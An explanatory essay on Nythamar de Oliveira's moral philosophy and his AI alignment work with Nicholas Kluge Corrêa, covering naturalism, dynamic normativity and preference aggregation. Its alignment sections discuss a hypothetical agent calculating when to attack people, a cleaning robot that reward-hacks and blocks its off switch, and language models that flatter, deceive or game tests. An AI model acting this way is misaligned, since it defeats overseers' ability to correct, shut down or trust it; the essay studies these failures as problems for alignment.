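# Nythamar de Oliveira on moral machines, dynamic normativity and AI governance

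## De Oliveira's career and his account of moral norms

Nythamar de Oliveira is a Brazilian philosopher who teaches ethics and political philosophy at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUCRS) in Porto Alegre. For most of his career he wrote about justice and democracy. Around 2012 he turned to what brain science means for ethics, and since 2020 he has also written about artificial intelligence, often with Nicholas Kluge Corrêa, whose doctoral work he supervised. In their joint papers, they ask how machines might learn human values and who should govern the technology. Both questions depend on where moral norms get their authority, a problem de Oliveira had already been working on for years.

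Value alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue goals and respect limits that fit human values. A hospital program that freed beds by sending patients home too early would be badly aligned, however well it scored on bed turnover. Machine ethics is the study of how artificial agents should behave, not how the people who build and use them should. Normativity is what makes rules, reasons and values bear on what people ought to do, and not only on what they do. Naturalism is the view that the methods and findings of the natural sciences can explain morality. It is hard to combine with normativity because science describes how things are, not how they ought to be. An engineer can learn from a survey which values people hold, but still has to decide which of them a machine ought to respect.

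### From political philosophy to neuroethics

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2021), de Oliveira studied some electronic engineering and earned two degrees in theology at Aix-en-Provence. He then studied philosophy at Villanova University and received a doctorate from the State University of New York at Stony Brook in 1994. His dissertation was on Kant, Nietzsche and Foucault. He taught at the Federal University of Santa Catarina until 1999, when he moved to PUCRS. His five books include a study of Foucault's social philosophy and a short introduction to John Rawls, the American theorist of justice. Many of his articles concern Kant, Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who ties the validity of norms to what people could agree on in open argument.

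Since 2012 he has coordinated a research group at the university's Brain Institute in neurophilosophy, which applies neuroscience to philosophical questions. One of its projects looked for the neural basis of moral decisions that people make in daily life and on Facebook. He translated into Portuguese *The Emotional Construction of Morals* by Jesse Prinz, an American philosopher whose work he draws on heavily. He also sits on the clinical bioethics committee of the university's hospital, according to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers.

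### Between Churchland and Parfit

Patricia Churchland, who coined the word "neurophilosophy", treats morality as a scheme for social behaviour shaped by interlocking brain processes. People care for kin and friends, read one another's mental states, solve social problems such as how to share scarce goods, and learn local practices through imitation, reward and punishment. In *Revisitando o debate entre naturalismo e normatividade* (2013), de Oliveira calls her case for this programme convincing but worries that it leaves open what people ought to do. Even if attachment and punishment fully explained why the people of a village keep their promises, that would not settle whether they ought to keep them. A strict naturalist can then reduce the "ought" to some natural fact or drop it altogether. The second option belongs with eliminativism, the doctrine that everyday talk of beliefs and desires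 is a failed theory of the mind. Churchland and her husband Paul are its best-known defenders. In *Revisiting the mind-brain reductionisms*, de Oliveira objects that the doctrine discards moral beliefs along with the rest.

The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit holds that some claims state irreducibly normative facts, which are not among the facts that natural and social scientists investigate. This view prevents morality from being reduced to natural facts, but it leaves unclear how normative facts could guide animals that evolved, feel and learn. De Oliveira places the view among "stricter, conservative" positions and quotes Parfit's classification of the alternatives, but does not argue against the view directly. He takes a sharper statement of what naturalists miss from the American Kantian Christine Korsgaard, who points to "normative self-government", the human capacity to act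 on the thought that one ought to.

De Oliveira looks for room between these positions by asking which naturalism is at issue. Prinz distinguishes four kinds:

- metaphysical naturalism, on which nothing exists that violates natural law;
- explanatory naturalism, on which every higher-level description must correspond in some systematic way to a natural one;
- methodological naturalism, on which people should investigate facts only by methods suited to natural facts;
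- transformation naturalism, on which people always revise their theories from inside the theories they already hold.

De Oliveira builds on transformation naturalism, which rules out a standpoint beyond all human belief and does not require translating "ought" into neuroscientific terms.

De Oliveira holds mitigated social constructionism, the view that people make norms in social life but human nature constrains which norms they can make. Values and institutions such as the family, money and government do not reduce to physical or natural properties, but they could not function or make sense without those properties. For example, chemical analysis of a banknote cannot reveal its value, but money could not exist without objects to carry it and brains able to keep track of debts.

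De Oliveira draws on the neuroscientist António Damásio for the constraint from nature. Damásio calls the unthinking self-regulation of living bodies basic homeostasis. Human groups also notice imbalances in their common life and respond with moral rules, laws and medicine, a process he calls sociocultural homeostasis. De Oliveira likens this second process to wide reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting moral judgments, principles and background theories to one another until they cohere. The likeness is loose, because a group can restore its balance by expelling a minority, while Rawls's method is meant to test whether anyone could justify doing so.

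The 2013 paper also contains a formal argument against giving norms any single foundation. De Oliveira lists ethical (N1), legal (N2), linguistic (N3), economic (N4) and epistemic (N5) normativity, the last being the standards by which a true belief counts as knowledge. N0 stands for absolute normativity, with divine command as the model. He then reasons:

(N1 ∨ N2 ∨ N3 ∨ N4 ∨ N5) → N0

¬N0

Therefore ¬(N1 ∨ N2 ∨ N3 ∨ N4 ∨ N5)

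Read literally, the conclusion abolishes ethics and law, which de Oliveira plainly does not want. The argument works better if each N stands for the claim that this kind of norm is the foundation of all the others. It is then valid, and depends mainly on the first premise, that every supposed foundation is an absolute in disguise. De Oliveira supports that premise with examples in *Reflective Equilibrium and Normative Reconstruction* (2014). One is the jurist Hans Kelsen, who traced each legal norm to a more basic one until he reached a basic norm. Others are Platonic and Thomist ethics, in which de Oliveira detects a hidden theology. The examples make the premise plausible for those theories. But Korsgaard, who rests morality on the autonomy of rational agents, would deny that her theory needs a God's-eye view, and a religious believer would reject the second premise, for which de Oliveira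 gives no argument. He adds that "nature" cannot take the place of N0 either, so the argument, if it works, also counts against a purely biological ethics. It is also the nearest he comes to a reply to Parfit.

### The case of Ritalin and Adderall

De Oliveira applies this position to drugs that may improve thinking in *On Ritalin, Adderall, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2016). Doctors prescribe Ritalin and Adderall for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and healthy people take them hoping to think better. Conservatives would keep such drugs for treatment, liberals would let patients improve on normal functioning, and transhumanists hope for a humanity free of disease and suffering. De Oliveira argues that neuroethics, the branch of ethics that deals with brain science and its uses, cannot supply ultimate grounds for any of these views.

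De Oliveira begins with the risks of frequent use, which include addiction, panic, psychosis and heart failure. The evidence that stimulants improve thinking in people without ADHD is weak, and he cites work by Irena Ilieva and Martha Farah that found effects on motivation at least as pronounced as those on cognition. These facts limit what a sensible norm could permit, but they do not determine what the norm should be. A correlation between a drug and a pattern of brain activity justifies nothing by itself, and a description of neurons leaves out a person's own reasons for wanting the drug.

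Social facts also matter in de Oliveira's account. According to the figures he uses, the richest tenth of adults own about 85% of the world's wealth and the poorer half own barely 1%. He expects costly enhancements to widen that gap, which is more plausible for brain implants than for pills already in common use. He quotes the neurologist Anjan Chatterjee, who wants enforceable policies to protect fairness and to shield people from pressure to take the drugs.

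Wide reflective equilibrium is meant to make all this coherent. Someone might start from the judgment that adults may do as they like with their own brains, add a principle of fair opportunity, and then consider the evidence about the drugs. They would have to revise the permissive judgment if trials found the pills useless and dangerous, whereas the fairness objection would be much weaker if the pills turned out safe and cheap. De Oliveira does not work through the steps in this detail. He concludes that neuroethics can allow people to justify "cosmetic" use of such drugs, and he keeps every prescription provisional, but he never says who may take which drug under what rules. The paper is therefore stronger as an argument for the procedure than as a demonstration of it. Nahra and Oliveira (2024), in *Neurotecnologia e filosofia da neurociência*, come closer to policy by raising the possibility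 of treating cognitive enhancement as a subject for legislation and as a primary social good, Rawls's term for things that citizens need whatever their plans in life.

### What makes a norm valid

A critic could accept most of this account and still object that de Oliveira has not explained what makes a norm valid, since some of the norms that people make and human nature permits are vile.

De Oliveira's own sources strengthen the complaint. He adopts the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that a social norm exists when enough people know of it, want to conform if others do, and expect others to conform. A caste rule can meet all three conditions. He also quotes the economist Peyton Young's observation that long-lived norms may come to look right and necessary even though they arose by chance.

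De Oliveira distinguishes whether a norm is valid from whether people follow it. In 2014 he described Brazilian drivers who roll past STOP signs. A social scientist can collect their reasons (there are no police around, they might be robbed, nobody else stops there), but none of these cancels the expectation that drivers ought to stop. By Bicchieri's test, the rule might hardly exist at such a crossing, so the "ought" must come from something other than local habit.

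De Oliveira first argues that it is a mistake to demand a final answer about where moral norms come from. He compares the question "What makes a moral action moral?" with Wittgenstein's remark that one can say neither that the standard metre in Paris is one metre long nor that it is not, because it is what people measure with. Moral norms likewise refer back to shared practices of language and social life, and there is no further standard behind those practices. The comparison is only partly helpful, since adopting a moral norm can wrong people in a way that choosing a unit of length does not.

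De Oliveira gives a fuller answer in the 2014 paper, where he holds that a normative claim is valid when people can universalise it and it results from wide reflective equilibrium within what he calls "a democratic ethos in the making". Validity is then the provisional result of a procedure, and new evidence or people the procedure had left out can correct it. This explains how a long-standing norm can be wrong. A caste rule, for example, is invalid because those at the bottom could not accept it on fair terms.

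He does not keep to it consistently. Earlier in the same paper he writes that valid claims are justified "precisely because they are fit for the survival and preservation of the species". If that were the reason, "ought" would rest on a biological fact, which is the reduction he set out to avoid. He also wavers on relativism. In 2014 he wanted to accept that cultures differ without accepting that moral truth differs with them. Two years later he wrote that relativism "will inevitably obtain" in liberal democracies, and that metaethical relativism, the view that the truth of a moral judgment depends on its context, makes good sense for a pluralist society. The democratic reading is more defensible, but it needs a fuller account than he gives of who takes part and what happens when two communities reach different equilibria. This gap is a practical problem for anyone trying to align a machine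 used in both communities.

### The move into AI

De Oliveira came to AI through neuroethics. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists "Naturalism & Normativity: Neuroethics & AI Ethics" as a research project for 2020–21, and in 2020 he published two papers with Corrêa, one on how AI systems might learn values and one on moral uncertainty. His 2019 edited collection covered bioethics, neuroethics and the emotions, and the one he co-edited in 2023 covered AI ethics as well as bioethics and neuroethics. By 2024 his neurophilosophy course was on the ethics of artificial intelligence, according to its syllabus, *Introduction to Neurophilosophy VIII* (de Oliveira and Barbosa 2024).

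Corrêa also led the PUCRS chapter of AIRES, the Artificial Intelligence Robotics Ethics Society, a student-led group that began at the University of California, Los Angeles, according to its AI Ethics Journal. The best evidence of de Oliveira's part in the chapter is *Contribuições escritas a respeito dos Projetos de Lei* (2022), a submission by Sarlet, Corrêa and de Oliveira to the Brazilian Senate on three AI bills. It describes the chapter as a research group in AI ethics and safety and as the society's first chapter outside the United States. It lists Corrêa as president and de Oliveira as a member of the advisory council. De Oliveira signed the covering letter as coordinator of the graduate programme in philosophy, and Corrêa signed for AIRES.

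He holds a more senior position in two later research networks. His PUCRS staff page, *Nythamar Hilario Fernandes de Oliveira Junior*, lists him as coordinator of RAIES, the Network for Ethical and Safe AI, and of RAIP, the Responsible AI Platform. FAPERGS, the research foundation of the state of Rio Grande do Sul, funds RAIES, and CNPq, Brazil's national research council, funds RAIP.

### Who wrote what

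De Oliveira is the sole author of the 2013, 2014 and 2016 papers on norms, naturalism and enhancement, and of two articles on AI from 2024 and 2025. The 2025 article, which is listed on PhilPeople, brings wide reflective equilibrium into a critical theory of AI.

He and Corrêa wrote the two 2020 papers and several on governance, including *Good AI for the Present of Humanity* (2021). He wrote the 2024 article on neurotechnology with the philosopher Cinara Nahra, and signed the Senate submission with Corrêa and the jurist Ingo Sarlet.

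*Dynamic Normativity* is Corrêa's doctoral thesis. It sets out conditions for aligning AI systems that learn, and tries out those conditions on language models. De Oliveira was an adviser, but the framework and experiments are Corrêa's.

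## The argument against programming values as fixed goals

In *Dynamic Models Applied to Value Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, Corrêa and de Oliveira (2020) argue that the most direct way to give a machine values, writing them down as a goal for it to pursue, becomes dangerous once the machine is powerful. They also argue that neither explicit rules nor neural networks have removed the danger. They suggest treating a machine's behaviour as the product of its control system, body and surroundings together. They revised the argument in *Dynamic Cognition Applied to Value Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Both versions are philosophical and contain no experiment or design for a machine.

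### Intelligence and final goals

The argument starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant system could in principle aim only to count grains of sand. More intelligence would make it better at counting without making it kinder. Engineers therefore cannot rely on good values to develop as systems become more intelligent.

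Corrêa and de Oliveira compare this with David Hume's observation that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The comparison is helpful, but it does not prove the thesis, because Hume's point is about which conclusions follow from which premises and Bostrom's is about which minds could exist. A philosopher who thinks that reason can discover moral truths could still accept that a machine might know them and ignore them. Someone who accepts Hume's gap could also expect a system that learns from human writing to pick up human goals, since training can give a system goals that do not follow logically from facts. The thesis is in any case only about what is possible, not how likely a particular system is to have bad goals.

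They also object on moral grounds to maximising anything. A utilitarian who maximises total welfare may end up violating someone's rights, and a machine that maximises a score could do the same. Efficiency does not guarantee that people could universalise the rule the machine follows. They treat this universalisability as a basic premise of deontological ethics, which judges acts by duties and not only by results.

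In the Portuguese version, Corrêa and de Oliveira (2020) go further, holding that people could not predict the means a superintelligent agent would use even if it had a "perfect" utility function (the formula that ranks outcomes for it). This is puzzling if "perfect" covers everything people care about, because terrible means would then score badly. It makes more sense if they mean a goal that is correct but incomplete.

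### When an agent would turn on people

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which develops work by Steve Omohundro, suggests what those means would be. Certain intermediate goals, mainly self-preservation and self-improvement, help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The sand counter cannot count once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. In 2020 Corrêa and de Oliveira ascribed such goals to any intelligent agent with a final goal, and in 2021 to almost any. The weaker claim is safer, since an agent whose final goal was to shut itself down would be an exception.

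An agent with these goals might still do better by cooperating with people. To state when it would stop, Corrêa and de Oliveira take a condition from Carl Shulman, who writes on the risks of advanced AI. Let p be the probability, in the agent's own estimate, that an attack would succeed. EU is expected utility, or how well the agent expects to do by its own goals. The agent attacks only if

p × EU(success) + (1 − p) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation)

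The left side is the probability-weighted average payoff of attacking. Suppose success is worth 100 to the agent, failure 0 and cooperation 40. The condition becomes 100p > 40, so the agent attacks only if it puts its chances of success above 0.4. The table shows the threshold for other values. All the numbers are invented.

| EU(success) | EU(failure) | EU(cooperation) | The agent attacks if |
|---|---|---|---|
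| 100 | 0 | 40 | p is above 0.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 80 | p is above 0.8 |
| 100 | −100 | 40 | p is above 0.7 |
| 30 | 0 | 40 | never |

Offering better terms for cooperating or penalizing failure raises the threshold, but neither stops an agent that is sure enough of winning. In the last row, the agent would do worse by winning than by cooperating, so no degree of confidence leads it to attack. Value alignment aims to bring about that case. The condition assumes that the agent calculates consistently, and nobody can measure these numbers in a real system, so it is more useful for sorting safety measures than for forecasting.

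### Errors in stating the goal

An AI can also do harm without attacking anyone. Specification errors occur when designers state a system's goal badly, so that harmful results follow even if the system learns perfectly from clear data. The 2021 version has the example of a cleaning robot that engineers reward for the amount of dirt it sucks up. The same robot can illustrate all three errors that Corrêa and de Oliveira discuss:

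- negative side effects, as when the robot knocks over a vase on the shortest route because nothing in its reward concerns vases;
- reward hacking, as when it empties its container onto the floor and sucks up the same dirt again, without end;
- resistance to interruption, as when it blocks its off switch because a robot that is off collects no dirt.

Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people interrupt and correct it. In 2020 Corrêa and de Oliveira knew of no way to guarantee this.

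They suggest that practically all these problems occur at the same point, when representations of values or goals lose their meaning or can be misinterpreted. They ask whether the whole approach of representing goals is "doomed to error".

The cleaning robot does not fit this diagnosis well. It collected dirt, as the engineers had rewarded it for doing, but they had measured the wrong thing. A robot built on quite different principles would go wrong in the same way if given the same reward. The off switch raises a separate problem, because a robot that understood its owner's meaning perfectly could still have a reason to block the switch.

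### Rules, networks and Dreyfus

Corrêa and de Oliveira direct this criticism at two traditions in AI. One is symbolic AI, which stores knowledge as symbols and manipulates them with if-then rules. Allen Newell, who developed a symbolic system called SOAR, held that natural minds also work this way. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics express ethics as rules. A robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. To follow these laws, a robot must know what counts as harm. A surgical robot, for example, would have to know that cutting someone open can help them.

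Most of their objections to symbolic AI, however, concern psychology. They argue that it ignores the timing of thought, treats the mind as a box inside the body, and has no good account of reflexes. These are reasons to doubt that people think by following rules, but they do not show that a machine that follows rules must behave badly.

Neural networks learn from examples or rewards, so nobody has to write the rules. Corrêa and de Oliveira find a problem with each way of teaching them values. A network that learns from labelled examples may pick up the wrong feature. They retell a story from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus about a network that seemed to recognise military vehicles among trees but had only learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Similarly, a network might learn to approve of polite requests when its trainers meant harmless ones. A network that learns from rewards may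 find ways to earn them without doing what its trainers intended, and one that depends on human approval can gain it by manipulating people. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. But people are inconsistent, and the system may mistake a smoker's habit for a considered value.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss. The system tries to serve a person's goals while uncertain what they are. It therefore lacks the fixed list of values that the argument is directed against, and it has some reason to accept correction, because a correction is evidence of what the person wants. In 2020 Corrêa and de Oliveira granted that this would deal with the problem of systems copying human mistakes, but objected that ambiguity and coordination problems remain. The objection is fair, because the method is unfinished, but it does not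 show that networks cannot learn values. The 2021 version leaves the method out.

For a deeper objection they turn to Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised symbolic AI using ideas from Martin Heidegger. Heidegger described human existence as being-in-the-world, meaning that people are already busy among things that matter to them and only sometimes step back to describe them. A carpenter reaches for a hammer without consulting a list of its properties. Dreyfus argued that a mind cannot work by holding a copy of the world, because the world is infinitely complex and people are finite. *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023) includes his example of people finding their way around a city, who need no internal map because what they learn is "sedimented" in how the city looks to them. If values are like this, a list of goals leaves out the practical know-how that gives the goals their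 meaning.

This is a strong objection to rule books, but it applies less clearly to neural networks. *Rejecting Cognitivism* uses Dreyfus's account of habit to liken networks to human thought, because a network is as hard to break down into meaningful parts as a habit is. Corrêa and de Oliveira themselves say that networks treat time, architecture, computation and representation in a similar way to the dynamic models they favour. Their remaining complaint is that networks have not solved the specification problems, but dynamic models have not solved them either.

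### Situated embodied dynamics

They propose situated embodied dynamics (SED), a model the cognitive scientist Randall Beer set out in 2000. "Situated" means that acting in an environment comes before describing it, and that the environment gives an action its meaning. "Embodied" means that an agent's physical form shapes what it does. For a robot, this includes its mechanics, hardware and software.

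"Dynamics" refers to the mathematics of change. A dynamical system has a set of possible states S, an ordered set of times T and an operator φ that takes it from one state to another. SED treats the brain, body and environment as systems that continuously change one another. A simplified case, with x for the state of a robot and y for the state of the room, would be:

dx/dt = f(x, y)

dy/dt = g(x, y)

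The robot and the room each affect how the other changes, so behaviour belongs to the whole system and not to the robot's controller alone. A researcher chooses the variables, finds the laws that describe how they change and looks for the patterns the system settles into.

Corrêa and de Oliveira say they do not reject representations altogether. People use them in language, writing and music, and a complete theory of cognition would probably draw on symbols, networks and dynamics. They doubt only that every inner state behind goal-directed behaviour stands for something. In 2020, following the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, they speculated that values might take the form of geometric shapes in a space of many dimensions.

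SED could describe the cleaning robot's cheating as a closed loop through the possible states, and a researcher could work out which changes to the robot or the room would break the loop. But the same mathematics describes honest cleaning just as well, so somebody still has to say that the office ought to end up clean. The argument itself uses Hume, and by that reasoning no account of how behaviour arises can settle which behaviour is right.

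Corrêa and de Oliveira concede that induction, including the kind they find in reflective equilibrium, cannot close Hume's gap between is and ought. They also doubt that naturalism can reduce alignment to a utilitarian programme, or that Kantian arguments can avoid the suspicion of projecting human traits onto machines. This leaves SED without a source of values. In 2020 they claimed only that it "can be an interesting model" for safe embodied systems. In 2021 they made the larger claim that the dynamic approach is more suitable for representing "normative and cognitive agency", but gave no new argument for it.

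### The argument after language models

Large language models are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then adjust using people's ratings of their answers. Nobody writes a definition of cruelty, yet in 2026 such a model can usually tell a cruel joke from a friendly one and explain the difference. It does this without a body, although Corrêa and de Oliveira had thought that a machine might need a nearly human design to understand human concepts. If grasping a value means applying the word well across new cases, neural networks can do much of it, and the general charge against them is mistaken.

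But the same models sometimes flatter people, deceive them or exploit loopholes in the tests used to score them. A model can explain honesty very well and still act dishonestly. This fits the orthogonality thesis, since knowing what people value is different from pursuing it, and the warning that rewards don't fully capture what designers mean. It does not fit the diagnosis that such failures occur because values have lost their meaning. Corrêa himself later turned to learning-based methods in his thesis, *Dynamic Normativity*.

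A follower of Dreyfus could reply that using moral words well is not the same as understanding them. Shakeri (2026) defends a similar view in *The Metaphysics We Train*, while granting that the engineering has succeeded. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weigh how relevant each part of a text is to the others, so they can find what matters in a context without endless rules. They also represent similar meanings as nearby points in a space of many dimensions, which resembles the geometry of values in the 2020 paper. But Shakeri argues that they lack care in Heidegger's sense, meaning that nothing is at stake for them. A model can put 60% on one reading of a situation and 40% on another, but cannot recognise that some situations call for commitment rather than a probability.

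Shakeri offers this as an interpretation and does not test it. It may be right about understanding, but it helps little with safety. People have plenty at stake and still lie to one another. A machine with something of its own to lose might have another reason to resist being shut down.

### Moral alignment and reflective equilibrium

In his later solo work, de Oliveira says much less about models of cognition and asks which values alignment is about. In *A decolonial critical theory of artificial intelligence* (2024), he still accepts that a superintelligence need not share human benevolence or humility. He argues that the most defensible approach to value alignment is to limit its normative aim to moral values, and he calls this part of the task moral alignment. The proposal is part of a wider argument about equality and digital democracy.

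In keeping with his mitigated social constructionism, he holds that nobody can explain moral values without social norms. He again draws on Peyton Young, here for the idea that norms can be represented as equilibria of games, which are patterns that no one gains by abandoning alone. For example, a digital assistant might book ten medical appointments so that its owner can choose among them later. This would be a failure of moral alignment, though not of obedience, because it serves the owner's goal but breaks a norm of fair queuing on which everyone else relies.

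This narrower aim leaves out some problems. The looping cleaning robot breaks no moral norm, yet no one would call it well aligned. An equilibrium can also be unjust, as a caste rule is. De Oliveira says moral alignment requires distinguishing moral from non-moral values, but he does not make the distinction and instead refers the matter back to the problem of naturalism and normativity.

He also leaves open whether a machine can be a moral agent. The 2020 paper defines machine ethics in terms of "artificial moral agents" but does not argue that any exist. On the 2024 account, taking part in a norm involves expecting others to conform and wanting to conform if they do. A machine would presumably need something like expectations and desires of its own to do this, and de Oliveira does not say whether it could have them. He does suggest, drawing on Spinoza, that physical processes such as those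 in AI could replicate a mind.

In 2025 de Oliveira proposed Rawls's wide reflective equilibrium as a method for the ethics and governance of AI. Suppose the developers of a medical chatbot start from the judgment that it should tell patients everything, and justify this by the principle of respect for autonomy. They then find evidence that some patients do not want a prognosis unless they ask for one. They might change the rule so that the chatbot first asks what the patient wants to know, and they might also come to understand autonomy differently.

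De Oliveira would combine Kant's demand to treat humanity as an end in itself with virtues that communities pass on and a utilitarian concern for well-being. He acknowledges the old suspicion that endless revision leads to relativism, and replies that people can improve or replace moral theories as they do scientific ones. That answers the worry about revision, but he doesn't say which of his three sources takes priority when they conflict. For example, if the truth would distress a patient and do no practical good, Kantian respect and utilitarian concern for well-being may support opposite choices.

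He is now much firmer on moral agency. He draws on Dora Kaufman, a Brazilian writer on AI, who holds that algorithms can act with some autonomy but are only technical agents. In her view, they lack consciousness, intentionality and emotion, and people cannot hold them morally responsible. Intentionality is the mind's capacity to be about something, as a fear may be about a dog, and de Oliveira says that it distinguishes living beings from machines. He offers little argument for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about Spinoza a year earlier. He does not say whether some future machine could acquire intentionality.

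If he is right, people revise the norms through reflective equilibrium and machines take no part in it. A machine has to follow the current norms and change when people change them. This gives him a better reason to distrust fixed goals than the 2020 theory of cognition did, because designers can state a goal exactly as they intend and later discover that it was wrong. It also makes corrigibility essential, but neither the joint paper nor his later work explains how to build a system that will accept correction.

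## Dynamic normativity and its trial on language models

Corrêa completed his thesis, *Dynamic Normativity*, in 2024 for the University of Bonn and PUCRS, advised by Michael Schulz and de Oliveira. Four years earlier, he and de Oliveira had looked to SED for an alternative to neural networks, but in the thesis he works with neural networks. He cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that systems that learn from data using a lot of computing power eventually outperform systems that rely on knowledge built in by researchers.

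Corrêa now traces misalignment to gradient-based learning, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its error on a task. Many networks can reach the same low error and behave differently afterwards, and developers cannot tell from the error which one they have trained. He asks what must be true of people, and what developers must do, for such a network to be aligned.

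### Choosing between moral theories

One part of his answer comes from an earlier joint paper. Kluge Corrêa and de Oliveira (2020), in *Metanormativity*, asked what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is right, and reviewed three methods from the philosopher William MacAskill. In their example, Ana is choosing between a meat loaf and a cheese loaf. She gives 30% credence to a theory on which a cow's death matters a great deal and 70% to one on which it does not matter at all. The expected choice-worthiness of an option A is

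EC(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

C(Tᵢ) is Ana's credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(A) is the value of option A under that theory. The meat loaf is worth −90 under the first theory and 10 under the second, and the cheese loaf is worth 5 under both. The meat loaf therefore scores 0.3 × (−90) + 0.7 × 10 = −20, and the cheese loaf scores 5. Ana should buy the cheese loaf, although meat is the better option under the theory she finds more likely.

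This works only if both theories' values are on the same scale. Otherwise, MacAskill's second method first equalises their variance, a measure of how widely each theory's values are spread. Kluge Corrêa and de Oliveira try this on a version of the example in which the second theory values the meat loaf at 1,000, and cheese wins again. But they divide by the variance, when equalising it requires dividing by its square root, the standard deviation. With that correction, the loaf each theory values more scores 1 and the other −1, so the meat loaf wins with a total of 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4.

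The third method, the Borda rule, is for theories that only rank options, and Corrêa later used it in his thesis. The joint paper also proposes combining these methods with expected utility theory, so that Ana could account for doubts about the facts too, such as whether her purchase affects any cow.

### What has to be true of people

*Dynamic Normativity* has four necessary conditions, which concern whether alignment by learning is possible at all, and three sufficient conditions, which tell developers how to go about it. One of Corrêa's own examples can illustrate all seven. A user greets a chatbot and asks what to call it. The necessary conditions are:

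1. Goals are fundamental to intelligent and intentional behaviour. Corrêa follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in defining mental states by what they do, so that machines can have goals and recognise them in others. The user's goal is to find out how to address the chatbot.
2. Intentions run through human behaviour. Anyone who watches a person carry boxes from one place to another soon works out the plan. The chatbot can likewise infer that the user wants a name and not a lecture on names.
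3. Preferences about what ought to be done run through human intentions. The user may want to be polite, and may also think that a machine ought not to pass for a person.
4. Through their actions, people leave traces of their preferences in their environment. Novels, letters and customer-service scripts are full of introductions that record how people think strangers should treat one another.

Corrêa infers that a system that accurately models human intentions and the human environment can learn human norms indirectly. He keeps this idea from the 2020 dynamic approach. Values form as people interact with their surroundings, so those surroundings are evidence of what people value.

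The evidence is often ambiguous. A polluted river, for example, does not show that anyone wanted pollution. The economist Amartya Sen objects that people also act out of commitment or because of a social rule, so their behaviour does not reveal what they prefer. Corrêa accepts that some preferences are invisible in behaviour and would also use what people say they want. This is a reasonable repair, but it suggests that the fourth condition is not strictly necessary, because a developer who can ask people depends much less on the traces they leave.

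### Combining preferences

The first sufficient condition is that an aligned system should combine human preferences coherently, in a way that resolves cases of uncertainty. The reason is that people disagree, even about a chatbot's name. Corrêa imagines four answers. Answer A gives the name Aira and nothing else. Answer B explains that a language model has no name and offers "assistant" instead. C is a cheeky introduction and D a polite one with an offer of help. His percentages match these 24 voters:

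| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 8 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D, A, B, C |
| 6 | D, A, C, B |
| 7 | B, C, D, A |

Developers mostly use methods based on majorities. One of these, ranked pairs, compares the answers two at a time and accepts the results from the largest margin down, skipping any that would complete a circle. These votes contain a circle: D beats A by 16 to 8, A beats B by 17 to 7, and B beats D by 15 to 9. B's win over D has the smallest margin, so ranked pairs skips it and D wins.

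The Borda rule takes account of how high each voter places each answer:

Score(x) = Σ Wᵢ × (answers ranked below x − answers ranked above x)

Wᵢ is the number of voters with ranking i. (Corrêa uses their share of the vote, which gives the same order.) A scores 12, B 8, D −4 and C −16, so A wins. The same voters would train the chatbot to be curt under one method and courteous under the other. Corrêa complains that developers rarely justify their choice of method.

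His case for Borda rests on the participation criterion. If new voters prefer one answer to another, their votes should not change the winner from the first to the second. If eight more people rank C and D joint first, B next and A last, ranked pairs switches from D to B, although all eight prefer D to B. Borda picks D. Corrêa says that Borda has kept D in the lead. This is a mistake, because A was leading under Borda before the eight voted. Borda still meets the criterion here, because the eight prefer D to A.

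Corrêa doesn't settle on one method, but suggests that developers could use a majority method at first and Borda for later updates. With these votes, that switch alone would change the winner from D to A before anyone new had voted. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable demands. Under both of these methods, a losing option can affect which of the others wins.

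### Learning from preferences

The second condition is that the signal a system learns from must include human preferences. A network adapts to whatever its trainers score, so anything they leave out of the score does not influence it. For this purpose, Corrêa treats what people approve of as right, a position philosophers call subjectivism.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on examples of good conversations. The chatbot learns to produce answers like D, but it does not learn that a rude answer is worse. To teach that, developers can train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to maximise

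R_H(θ) − β × D_KL

θ stands for the chatbot's internal numbers and R_H for the reward its answers earn. D_KL measures how far its answers have drifted from those of the original model, and β sets how much that matters. Without the second term, the chatbot might drift into strange text that happens to fool the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. For a request x with a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, it trains the chatbot to increase

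β × [log(π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)) − log(π(r|x) / π₀(r|x))]

π is the probability that the chatbot gives an answer and π₀ the probability that the original model would have given it. The quantity grows as the chosen answer gains ground on the rejected one. If Borda has put A above C, for instance, DPO makes the plain introduction more likely relative to the cheeky one.

### Limiting harm

The third condition requires guardrails against harmful and unintended consequences. Corrêa doesn't think a machine should carry out a majority's wishes when they would hurt a minority. He also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it.

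He borrows from Alex Turner, who designed a penalty for agents that learn from rewards:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the situation, a is an action and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ is how well the agent could still do at some other goal i. A robot that breaks a vase has made many possible goals harder to reach, so it incurs a penalty even if its own task has nothing to do with vases. Corrêa's version for chatbots simply adds the score of a filter model, R_C, to the reward:

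R = R_H + σ × R_C

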